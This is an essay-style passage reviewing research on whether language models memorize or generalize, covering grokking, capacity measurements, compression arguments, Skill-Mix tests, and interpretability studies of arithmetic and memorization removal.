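Morris and colleagues write in their abstract that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity fills. Alethea Power and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 for a different effect, which they saw in small transformers trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The models soon got nearly all their training examples right, but they only began to get new ones right much later in the same training run.

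In the original sense, grokking is a delay within one training run on a fixed dataset. Morris and colleagues compare separate models, each trained on a dataset of a different size, and use the word for the improvement that appears with larger datasets. A model that groks in the original sense has already fitted its training examples, so it generalizes even though it had enough room for them.

### Networks with room to spare

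In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues directly tested whether a network that can memorize its data will do so instead of generalizing. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. They trained the same networks once with the true labels and once with random ones. The random labels carry 3.3 bits each, or 166,000 bits in total, and a network can fit them only by storing them.

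| Network | Parameters | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| Same | 1.65 million | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 1.74 million | True | 100% | 52.4% |
| Same | 1.74 million | Random | 100% | 10.5% |

The networks fit random labels, which showed that they had room to store an answer for every training image. This took only about 0.1 bits per parameter. Networks trained this way inevitably did no better than chance on new images. The same networks could have stored the true labels too, but when trained on them, they learned something that also worked on new images.

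These runs used none of the usual measures against memorization, such as weight decay. With the true labels, Inception still generalized well, classifying 85.8 per cent of new images correctly. Adding weight decay and slightly altered copies of the training images raised this to 89.1 per cent. A larger version of Inception gave similar results on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. It fitted 95.2 per cent of the random labels, and when trained on the true labels it classified 59.8 per cent of new images correctly.

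When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted them all. The networks' accuracy on new images fell steadily as the share of random labels rose. So a network can memorize labels that follow no pattern while learning the pattern in the rest.

The random labels show that a network can give the right label for every training image without storing the image in full. The networks therefore had room to memorize what the task required, even though they may have lacked room for the images themselves, which take up about 150 megabytes. A language model is different because it has to predict the text itself. Still, if only a shortage of room could produce generalization, these networks would have performed at chance on new images.

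Researchers still don't know why they did better. Many suggest that training tends to find simple solutions even when there is room for complicated ones. Zhang and colleagues examined a version of this idea in linear models, where training tends to find the exact fit with the smallest parameters. On a collection of handwritten digits, a solution of size 220 had an error of 1.2 per cent on new images. When they processed the images differently, the error halved to 0.6 per cent, but the solution's size rose to 390. Small parameters alone therefore don't predict how well a model generalizes.

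*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) makes a broader objection. Classical theorems guarantee that if a training method chooses from a limited enough class of models, the chosen model's error on new data will probably be close to its error on the training data. The newer accounts instead call an individual model simple because it has small parameters or a short description, and no theorem connects that kind of simplicity with good predictions. The objection is to the explanation, not to the fact that networks with spare room generalize.

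### A race between memorizing and generalizing

Song and Ye measured both capacity to memorize and generalization in the same small transformers, using modular division. Dividing 3 by 5 modulo 7 means finding a number that, when multiplied by 5, gives 3 more than a multiple of 7. The answer is 2, because 5 × 2 is 10, which is 3 more than 7. For each prime number *p* there are *p*(*p* − 1) such problems. Song and Ye trained the models on a random half of them and tested them on the other half.

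Song and Ye found that models generalized without delay even when they had much more capacity than they needed to memorize their training data. With the prime 107, storing the 5,671 training answers separately takes about 38,400 bits. That would fill a model with about 49,000 parameters, at the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured on random data. In at least one of ten runs, a model with about 137,000 parameters, which had 2.8 times the capacity needed to store every answer, was getting new problems right as soon as it had fitted its training examples.

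They explain this by comparing two times, both measured in epochs (passes through the training data). The memorization time is how long a model takes to reach 99 per cent accuracy on random data with the same number of bits as the division problems. The generalization time is how long it takes to reach 99 per cent on division problems it hasn't seen. If generalizing is faster, the model learns a method for dividing before it has memorized the answers. Otherwise it memorizes the training answers first and generalizes later, which is grokking in the original sense.

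The memorization time depends mainly on how full the model would be. If *f* is the share of its capacity that the data would take up, then

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.1\, e^{11.1 f}$$

A model memorizes its training data in about 37 epochs if the data would fill a tenth of its capacity, and in about 3,100 if they would fill half. This suggests why spare room doesn't always lead to memorization, since a model may have twice the capacity it needs and still memorize very slowly. The fit covers values of *f* from 0.02 to 0.51. It leaves out the roughly one quarter of runs that didn't reach 99 per cent within the 5,000-epoch limit, so it probably understates the time for the fullest models.

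Generalization time also falls as models grow, but more slowly. Doubling the number of parameters roughly halves it. By Song and Ye's fitted rules, the model with 137,000 parameters would take about 640 epochs to memorize and 190 to generalize. A model four times as large would take about 33 epochs to memorize and 41 to generalize, so it would memorize first.

Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the model size at which the two times were equal (the crossing point) had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the size at which delays began. It predicted the onset of delays better than capacity alone did. But delays typically began in models 32 per cent smaller than the crossing point. Some of this difference may come from the definition of a delay. Song and Ye count a model size as grokking consistently if, in all ten runs, training accuracy reaches 99 per cent before accuracy on new problems reaches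 98 per cent, even if the gap is a single epoch. With the prime 107, the shortest delay at 145,000 parameters was one epoch, which is very weak evidence that the model memorized everything first.

According to the fitted rules, no model size should grok consistently for primes above about 168. The range of sizes that grokked consistently did shrink as the primes grew, and no size tested at 193, 197 or 199 did so. But Song and Ye found five exceptions to the predicted limit between 173 and 191.

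The evidence for a race between memorization and generalization is good for this task but limited. The main comparison used only ten primes, and the generalization times come from the same runs as the delays. The offset's size varied with the training settings, and for many settings the researchers couldn't locate both the crossing point and the start of the delays. They also note that a model may be memorizing while it learns to generalize, so the two times are not cleanly separate. They have not yet tried the method on natural text.

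### When a shortage does force sharing

Song and Ye's smallest successful models are the best evidence for the original theory. For several primes, the smallest models to get nearly all the training and test problems right were slightly too small to store the training answers separately, at the capacity measured for that kind of training. They must have used regularities in division, and other researchers have traced circuits that carry out modular arithmetic in similar models. But somewhat larger models also learned general solutions, even though they had enough room to store the answers separately, so generalization did not depend on a lack of room.

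A model that runs out of room generalizes only if its training data has regularities and training can find them. When Morris and colleagues trained models on more random data than they could hold, the models stored part of it and left the rest unpredicted. A model trained on too much text could likewise memorize some passages and fail to predict others.

Morris and colleagues' text results therefore show that, in small models, running out of capacity correlates with predicting new text better. This correlation can be used to predict roughly where the improvement begins, but the results don't separate the effect of a full model from that of more varied text. Llama 3 8B's training text exceeds the model's capacity more than a thousandfold, so the model couldn't have stored most of it. It might still have learned to predict new text if it had had room for everything.

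## What does the gap imply about structure inside the model?

People often take the gap between a model's capacity and its training data as evidence that the model has found the structure behind the data. Written out in full, the argument has two premises and three conclusions:

1. The training data contain far more information than the model can store.
2. The model predicts text well even when the text played no part in its training.
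3. So it can't be succeeding by recall alone.
4. So it encodes regularities in the data.
5. So it has an internal structure that mirrors the source of the data.

The source in the last step could be the grammar of English, or the world that people were writing about.

The first premise alone shows only that the model didn't keep most of its data. It was also true of the models that Morris and colleagues trained on more random tokens than they could memorize, and random tokens contain no regularities to learn.

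The argument depends mostly on the second premise. No model, however large, can recall text written after its training ended. If it predicts such text well, it must be using something that old and new text have in common. The same reasoning applies even to models with enough room to memorize their training data, such as the image networks that could store an answer for every training picture.

The second premise needs careful testing because newly written text often contains older text. The deletion experiments of Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that a text isn't necessarily new just because the training data contains no exact copy of it.

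A model's limited storage restricts how it can generalize. A program that stored its whole training corpus could predict how a new passage continues by finding the most similar stored passages and copying what came next. It would do better than chance on new text, although its only general knowledge would be a rule for judging similarity. Llama 3 8B can't do this with its full corpus, which contains over a thousand times more information than the model can store.

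### A model that only counts letters

An n-gram model predicts text from counts of short sequences. A three-letter version records how often each letter follows each pair of letters, such as how often "e" follows "th". With 26 letters and a space, it needs 27³, or 19,683, counts, which take up 79 kilobytes at four bytes each. The raw text that Meta used to train Llama 3 is about 750 million times larger.

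If every character is equally likely, encoding one takes 4.75 bits. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that three-letter statistics reduce this to about 3.1 bits for ordinary English. This raises the probability given to the correct character, on average, from about 4 per cent to about 12. The same statistics work on new text, because "e" often follows "th" there too.

The first four steps of the argument hold for this tiny model: its data exceed its capacity, it predicts unseen text better than chance, it can't be reciting, and it encodes real regularities. But those regularities are only local statistics about spelling. The model contains no grammar and no facts about the world, so the fifth step doesn't follow from the other four.

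The letter counts don't predict well, at 3.1 bits per character. LLaMA-7B needs only 0.71 bits on text8, which uses the same 27 characters, so it gives the right character an average probability of 61 per cent. This is a fair reason to treat the two differently, but it makes the argument depend on how well the model predicts rather than on the size of the gap, which is far wider for the letter counts than for any large language model.

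Longer sequences would improve the n-gram model, but the table soon becomes too large. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 3 × 10²⁵ sequences of five tokens. Most of these never occur, but as sequences get longer, nearly every one in the corpus is unique, and the table approaches the size of the corpus. A model as small as Llama 3 8B must therefore share information between contexts with different wording. This conclusion depends on both the model's size and the quality of its predictions, and it does not establish what information the model shares.

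### Sums that no table could hold

A stronger version of the argument uses tasks with an enormous number of possible questions, such as addition. There are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits. Each sum takes about 34 bits, so a table of all the sums would take 3.4 × 10²¹ bits. A model with a trillion parameters holds about 3.6 × 10¹² bits, enough for the sums of one pair in a billion. Even if it could use all 16 bits of every parameter, it could store the sum of only one pair in 200 million.

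Suppose researchers draw 1,000 pairs of numbers at random and the model adds most of them correctly. A lookup table that lists each answer separately would have about a one in a million chance of containing even one of those pairs, so high accuracy rules out such a table. The researchers also don't need to search the training data for the pairs, because even if all 15 trillion of Llama 3's training tokens were sums, at ten tokens each, they would cover only about one pair in 70 million.

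*Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates the limits of lookup tables with the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, which can't give the answer to 13 × 12. A model that answers questions outside any table it could hold must be doing some computation to answer them.

It need not be computing addition, however. Suppose a model works out each digit of a sum from the two digits in that column and those in the next two columns to the right. It will miss a carry that starts further away and passes through columns whose digits add up to nine. In a random pair of digits, the chance of a sum of ten or more is 0.45 and the chance of exactly nine is 0.1. The rule first fails when a column that produces a carry has two nines in a row to its left, which has a probability of

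$$0.45 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0045$$

at each of eight possible positions. So the model would get about 96 per cent of random ten-digit sums exactly right. It would also calculate that 9,999,999,999 + 1 = 9,999,999,000.

If the model looked only one column to the right, it would still answer about 65 per cent of random sums correctly. A high score on random sums rules out a memorized table, but to tell a complete method from partial rules, researchers need problems that are rare in a random sample, such as those with long chains of carries. Even a perfect score wouldn't show which of several correct methods the model uses.

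### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses a lookup table to argue that behaviour can't settle whether something is intelligent. He holds that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation but process information differently, and that this difference can decide whether the behaviour is intelligent.

His example is a machine that stores every possible hour-long conversation in which its own side sounds like a sensible person. After each remark from the human, it finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and gives the next line. The machine would seem intelligent to anyone talking to it, even though it only looks up its lines and all the intelligence went into preparing them.

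Nobody could build Block's machine. If a sensible conversation has 1,000 tokens and each token involves about 3 bits of choice, the machine would have to store about 2³⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰³, conversations. This doesn't refute Block, who only needs the machine to be possible in principle, but it does show that no actual language model works this way. A model's storage capacity is the kind of internal fact Block considers relevant, and combined with the model's behaviour, it rules out his table while leaving many other kinds of processing possible.

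Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks its linguistic behaviour is what shows this. He compares the machine to a man who recites romantic poetry to a woman while someone else whispers him the lines. The comparison fits a model that recites a memorized novel, but not one that correctly adds two randomly drawn numbers, since nobody prepared that answer.

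Some critics describe language models as drawing at random on combinations of words from their training text. *Representation in large language models* points out that this can be a description of only the task of predicting text, which leaves open which algorithm the model uses. It can also be a claim about the algorithm, namely that the model draws its outputs from a learned table. The size calculations are evidence against that claim.

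Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn against the related mistake of denying that a system has some ability merely because one can describe its workings in simpler terms, such as next-token prediction. They call this the redescription fallacy. The opposite mistake is to assume that a system has an ability because it produces the right output. Avoiding both requires evidence about how the model works.

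### Combinations that the training data can't cover

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) makes a counting argument that compares the number of possible skill combinations with the amount of training data. The argument doesn't depend on the model's capacity.

Suppose language involves 10,000 skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. These skills can form about 4 × 10¹⁴ sets of four. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains 30 billion passages of 500 tokens. If understanding each passage takes eight skills, each passage demonstrates 70 sets of four, and the whole corpus demonstrates at most about 2 trillion sets, or 0.5 per cent of the total. A model that could handle even 10 per cent of the sets must have learned to handle many that it never saw.

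To explain how models might reach that point, Arora and Goyal use the scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models:

$$L(N,D) = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *L* is the loss per token on unseen text. The constant 1.61 estimates the entropy of the text in nats per token, which is about 2.3 bits. The other two terms are the excess loss, which a better model could avoid. Increasing both *N* and *D* tenfold roughly halves this excess.

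The theory assumes that each piece of text needs a random set of skills, and that errors on simple comprehension questions are roughly proportional to the excess loss. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10 per cent of pieces, and a model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data, makes mistakes on 5 per cent. If the pieces are joined into random pairs, the larger model makes a mistake in about 10 per cent of the pairs, which is the smaller model's rate on single pieces. Each joined piece needs twice as many skills, and these can be regrouped as random pairs of skills. The theory's guarantees about the smaller model's single skills therefore also apply to the larger model's pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase extends them to sets of four.

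The theory doesn't explain why models generalize, since the scaling law it relies on already describes performance on unseen text. This is a more precise form of the second premise. The assumption that skills combine randomly is also doubtful, because skills cluster by subject in real text. And the theory doesn't define what it means to combine skills, so it can't show how a model combines them.

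### Testing new combinations

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested this ability directly in *Skill-Mix*. They listed 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing or duelling. They asked chatbots to use *k* randomly chosen skills in a few sentences about a random topic. An answer got full marks if it used every skill properly, kept to the topic, made sense and was short enough.

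To estimate how many of these combinations could have appeared in training, they used a simple bound:

$$\text{share of combinations already seen} \;\le\; p_s^{\,k}\, p_t\, L$$

where *p*ₛ is the average frequency of a skill, *p*ₜ is the average frequency of a topic and *L* is the number of sentences in the corpus. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training data, so they estimated these numbers from RedPajama, an open corpus, as 0.0144, 0.0022 and 50 billion. The strictest version of the test left out 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the answer mentioned it by name.

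| Skills combined | GPT-4, full marks | GPT-4, strictest version | Most combinations that could be in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | No useful limit |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | No useful limit |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | No useful limit |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | 7% |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | 0.1% |

With six skills, GPT-4 succeeded on far more combinations than the corpus could contain, so nearly all of its successes must have been new. With five skills, at least two fifths were new. No other model's results provided similar evidence. In the strictest version of the test, GPT-3.5 got full marks on 4 per cent of combinations of three skills and on no combinations of four.

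The figures for five and six skills seem to depend on very few answers. Yu and colleagues tested 100 combinations of each size, and removing those with a common skill would leave about 32 of the six-skill combinations. A success rate of 8 per cent would then mean two or three successes. Even a single success would probably be a new combination if at most one combination in 1,000 was in the corpus. With five skills, there are too few cases for the difference between 7 and 12 per cent to mean much.

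The bound also assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. GPT-4 graded its own answers, and each score is the best of three attempts. Five language researchers also tried grading, but they differed from one another more than their average differed from GPT-4's grades, so human grading wasn't clearly better.

*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) tested whether smaller models could learn to combine skills. After further training on texts that combined two or three skills, they got better at combining four or five, including skills left out of this extra training. Their original training had already covered the individual skills, so the extra training apparently improved their ability to combine them. This is good evidence for the fourth step, since a model that can reuse a skill in new combinations must have learned more than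 particular passages. It doesn't show that the model represents skills separately, the way the theory describes them.

### Is compression the same as understanding?

Some researchers would reject the demand for further evidence, because they think that compressing data well enough amounts to understanding it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin gives the classic statement of this view. In *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002), he treats a theory as a computer program that calculates observations, and comprehension as explaining many facts with few assumptions. In *Epistemology as Information Theory* (2005), he adds that a theory must be smaller than the facts it explains, because otherwise a program that listed the facts would count as a theory of them.

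By this standard, Llama 3 8B is part of a theory of its training text, since the parameters and the remainder together take up about a tenth as much space as the original. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter turned the same idea into a contest that rewards improvements in compressing a billion characters of Wikipedia, as Baldrson reports in *'Hutter Prize' for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge Increased to 500,000€*. The size of the program that unpacks the file also counts, so nobody can win by hiding the text in a huge model.

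Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the case for neural networks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, he argued that a good compressor given two datasets together will find and use the patterns they share. If *K* is the length of the shortest program that outputs some data, the ideal saving is

$$K(X) + K(Y) - K(X,Y)$$

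This quantity measures what *X* and *Y* have in common, apart from small terms. If *X* is a huge collection of ordinary text and *Y* is a set of exam questions with answers, a large saving means compressing the text also helps with the exam. Sutskever argued that large networks trained by gradient descent approximate this ideal compressor. His example was a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which a network trained only to predict the next pixel of an image learned features that also helped classify images.

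The formula describes a perfect compressor, which nobody can build, so the argument depends on how closely real networks approximate one, and the evidence for that is indirect. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, calls it a prevailing view that effective compression can give rise to intelligence. It cites the finding by Huang and colleagues that scores on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics rise almost linearly with how well a model compresses text. Compression is therefore a good guide to ability across the models tested, but the result doesn't show what structure those models contain.

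A formal link between prediction and compression doesn't show this either. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves that good next-token models are equivalent to good compression schemes of a restricted type, called monotone. The equivalence concerns how well a scheme compresses, so it doesn't distinguish between equally good predictors with different internal workings. Anyone who equates compression with understanding must also accept that the table of letter counts has a little understanding. Chaitin's supporters could accept this and say that understanding comes in degrees, but then "understanding" no longer implies the internal structure in the fifth step.

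In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) object that some compression explains nothing. Johannes Kepler condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by writing them in shorthand, without learning anything about the sky. On their account, understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts are related. This makes the subject predictable, and what is predictable doesn't need to be stored separately. Understanding therefore leads to compression, but other methods, such as shorthand, can produce it too.

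Unlike the shorthand, though, Kepler's laws predict where Mars will be next year. Language models also predict new data, so they are more like Kepler than like the stenographer. Queloz and Beckmann allow for this, since they expect a system trained only for accurate prediction to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for people to follow. They argue that human understanding is simpler, partly because people have to demonstrate it to others and teach it.

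### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested the fifth step on data whose source they knew exactly. They used Newton's laws to simulate planets moving around a sun, then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. The training data covered 10 million solar systems in 20 billion tokens, each representing one of 7,000 possible coordinate values. Uncompressed, that is about 650 times what the model could store at 3.6 bits per parameter, but orbits are so regular that the data would compress to far less.

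The model predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. The researchers then trained it further on a small number of examples to give the force on each planet. In Newtonian mechanics this follows a simple law,

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and *r* is the distance between them. A model that had organized its knowledge around Newton's laws should have learned this task easily. Instead, its predictions were poor. When the researchers used a program to find the formula that best fitted them, they got a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

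Part of this test may be unfair, because the positions contain almost no information about a planet's mass. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its path around a much heavier sun barely depends on it. The positions do give the planet's distance to the sun, though, and three of the five formulas leave that out.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of model on lists of moves, and each model's top choice of next move was legal about 90 per cent of the time. When they trained a model further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that still allowed the right next moves. They conclude that the models group together boards that allow the same next moves.

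A perfect predictor must distinguish any two histories that lead to different futures. For example, two Othello boards may allow the same moves now but different ones later, so predicting the whole game perfectly requires telling them apart. This is the best argument for the fifth step, but it applies to real models only as far as their predictions approach perfection. Even perfect prediction doesn't determine how a model organizes these distinctions or whether it can use them for a new task.

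In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the model received its data. Splitting each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens meant that neighbouring positions began training as unrelated symbols. After training, the model had recovered only a map of space too rough for working out distances. The researchers therefore trained new transformers on simulated orbits with continuous coordinates, adding noise to the earlier positions so that small errors wouldn't build up.

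The researchers then varied how many earlier positions the model could use, and tested how well a linear formula could recover physical quantities from its internal activity. A model given 100 positions encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the forces less well (about 0.9). A model given only two positions encoded the forces better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The training had therefore produced Kepler's description of an orbit as an ellipse in the first model and Newton's description in terms of forces in the second.

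The model with Kepler's description also predicted more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the better predictor would therefore have meant choosing the model that represented the forces less well. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues describe this model as effectively memorizing its training distribution. That seems too harsh, because the ellipse is a real regularity that follows from Newton's laws, and the model had to fit a new one to every orbit, though this wouldn't help with a problem where the paths aren't ellipses. The researchers could tell the two models apart only because they already knew which quantities to look for, and they say that a system meant to discover unknown laws would need a way to find those quantities without that knowledge.

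## Are memorized text and general ability stored separately?

A model's size and accuracy can rule out a lookup table, but they don't show what the model uses instead. To find out, researchers trace how a network computes an answer, or remove part of the network and test which abilities get worse. Much of this work concerns arithmetic, because people already know several ways to add and can check whether a network uses one of them.

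### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The dimensions they give imply that it had about 227,000 parameters. The network could hold about 178,000 bits if it stored 0.785 bits per parameter, the rate Song and Ye measured in other small transformers. That is twice the space needed for a table of all the sums.

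The network soon got all its training pairs right, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it got nearly all the other pairs right too. By examining the trained parameters, the researchers worked out its method. The network places each number *n* on a circle at an angle of 2π*kn*/113, where *k* is a fixed whole number. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and since whole turns make no difference, totals of 113 or more wrap around automatically. The network scores each possible answer *c* with

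$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 only for the right answer. On a single circle, though, the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Wrong answers that come close on one circle generally score lower on the others.

To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, and its accuracy fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, its predictions improved slightly, probably because those frequencies were left over from memorization. In their account, the network first memorizes its training pairs, then gradually builds the circles, and finally loses the memorized answers because weight decay shrinks the parameters that hold them. Accuracy on new pairs jumps only in this last phase. *A Toy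 Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorized answers as noise that interferes with the general method until they are removed. So for part of the training, one small network held both the memorized answers and the general method, and the researchers could tell them apart by frequency.

Other networks may solve the same problem differently. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found a second method for modular addition, which they called "pizza", and networks that ran several methods in parallel. A method can also be hard to recognize. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found patterns spread over every frequency and concluded that networks multiply in a less orderly way than they add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds a compact pattern after rewriting each number as a power of a fixed base, so that multiplying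 numbers becomes adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, or 5.

### Adding with many narrow rules

Large language models pick up arithmetic while learning to predict text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 8B and three other models on short problems such as 226 − 68, in which every number was one token, and found no single compact method. Llama 3 8B has enough capacity for a lookup table of answers. About 500,000 additions have a total of 1,000 or less, and at 10 bits each their answers would take up less than 0.02 per cent of what the model can store.

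To find the parts of the model that matter, the researchers ran it on one problem, replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads carried the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produced the answer. In each of those layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5 per cent, were enough. (A neuron here is a unit in an MLP layer that responds to some pattern in its input and raises or lowers the scores of certain tokens.)

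Most of these neurons followed narrow rules. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Several such rules can together pick out one answer. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would get a boost from both. If a third raised the scores of numbers from 140 to 160, only 158 would get a boost from all three.

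An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a rule. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that rule applied, and had less effect on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because several types of rule support each answer. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the problem, brought accuracy close to zero.

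Each rule covers many problems, so a collection of rules is much more general than a table of answers. Unlike the method with circles, though, it doesn't guarantee a right answer to every problem. When Llama 3 8B got a problem wrong, it had enough relevant neurons, but their combined push toward the right answer was slightly weaker. Nikankin and colleagues chose their categories of rules by inspecting neurons, so they may have missed structure that people don't easily recognize. They also say that models that read numbers one digit at a time might add differently.

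Later work suggests that the rules may draw on a more general mechanism. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama 3.1 8B uses one mechanism to add ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The mechanism consists of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with a period of 10, for instance, represents the last digit. The paper describes the mechanism as several parallel computations, each ambiguous by itself, with only one answer consistent with all of them.

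That is close to what Nikankin and colleagues describe. A neuron that responds most strongly to numbers ending in 8 could be using the circle with period 10. A model could therefore represent numbers in the same way for many tasks and still use many narrow rules to produce the answers. It may also interpret problems in a common way before applying those rules. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites evidence that language models first convert a word problem into an abstract operation and then calculate, and it looks for neurons that contribute to the same sum in symbols, words and computer code.

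### Removing rarely used directions

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate memorized text from the rest of a model without tracing any particular task. They split each matrix of parameters *W* into components that each respond to one input pattern *v* and produce one output pattern *u*:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{curvature}_{ij} \approx \lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

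Here *C* is the strength of each component, μ measures how active the input pattern is on average, and λ measures how sensitive the loss is to the output pattern. Curvature is how sharply the loss rises when a component changes, averaged over a sample of about 20 million tokens.

Earlier research had linked memorized examples to high curvature, but averaging curvature across texts reverses this, so components used for many texts rank above those used for only a few. For example, a component with a curvature of 1,000 for one text in a million and almost none for the others averages about 0.001, while one with a curvature of 1 for half of all texts averages 0.5.

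The researchers edited three layers of OLMo 2 7B, keeping the highest-ranked components that made up 60 per cent of the total curvature and setting the rest to zero. The ranking required no list of memorized passages, although they used one to choose which layers to edit. On test passages selected because the original model could recite them, the edit reduced the share it reproduced from 99.9 per cent to 3.4 per cent. On a separate set of historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9 per cent to 16.1 per cent. The edited model needed about 0.26 more bits per token to encode ordinary text. The edit harmed other abilities to very different degrees.

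| Ability | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93 to 99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74 to 86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66 to 74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3 to 16% |

Comparing questions with and without a source text is especially informative because both require much the same reading and writing skills. Among facts recalled from memory, accuracy on the least common kinds, such as the name of a company's chief executive, fell by 78 per cent, while accuracy on some of the most common kinds hardly changed. In one word problem, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning exactly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

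The loss of arithmetic doesn't show whether the model had used narrow rules for particular numbers or an exact, general method for adding. Narrow rules would rank low, but a general method might too, since most text contains few sums. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that low-ranked components could hold precise, sophisticated mechanisms.

The components needed for recitation can also be found without measuring curvature. A simpler edit, which removed the components that contributed least to each matrix, reduced recitation to 3.0 per cent of the passages and 17.5 per cent of the quotations, and its effect on ordinary text was similar to that of the curvature method. The curvature method had a clearer advantage on quotations in a model with 1 billion parameters, which still recited 27.7 per cent of them after that edit, compared with 39.6 per cent after the simpler one.

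The strongest evidence that memorized and general information can be separated comes from an image classifier. The researchers trained it on photographs, a tenth of which had random labels. It originally gave the mislabelled photographs their random label 81.6 per cent of the time and their true label 10.5 per cent of the time. After a similar edit, it gave the random label 3.5 per cent of the time and the true one 66.5 per cent, and its accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The classifier had evidently learned enough to recognize most of the mislabelled objects, but the memorized labels had overridden that knowledge.

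### Can recall and perplexity be compared?

Rounding parameters to fewer digits damages a whole model without aiming at any part of it. In *Bits and Memories*, the 410-million-parameter model that lost nearly three quarters of its verbatim recall at 4 bits also got worse at predicting text like its training data. Its perplexity rose from 8.88 to 15.35, or about 73 per cent. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average code length per token, so a perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. The paper compares the two losses with a ratio it calls selectivity:

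$$s = \frac{\log(\text{share of recall kept})}{\log(\text{old perplexity}/\text{new perplexity})} = \frac{\log 0.273}{\log 0.579} \approx 2.4$$

Selectivity was above 1 for every rounded model in the study. The paper concludes that rounding erases memorized text faster than general ability, and suggests that memorized text depends on more finely tuned parameters.

But a small loss per token can look like a large loss of memory, because a passage counts as recalled only if all 32 tokens of its ending are right, while perplexity is an average over single tokens. If errors were independent, a drop from about 99.4 to 95.5 per cent in the chance of getting each token right would be enough to reduce complete endings from 83 to 23 per cent, the fall the paper reports.

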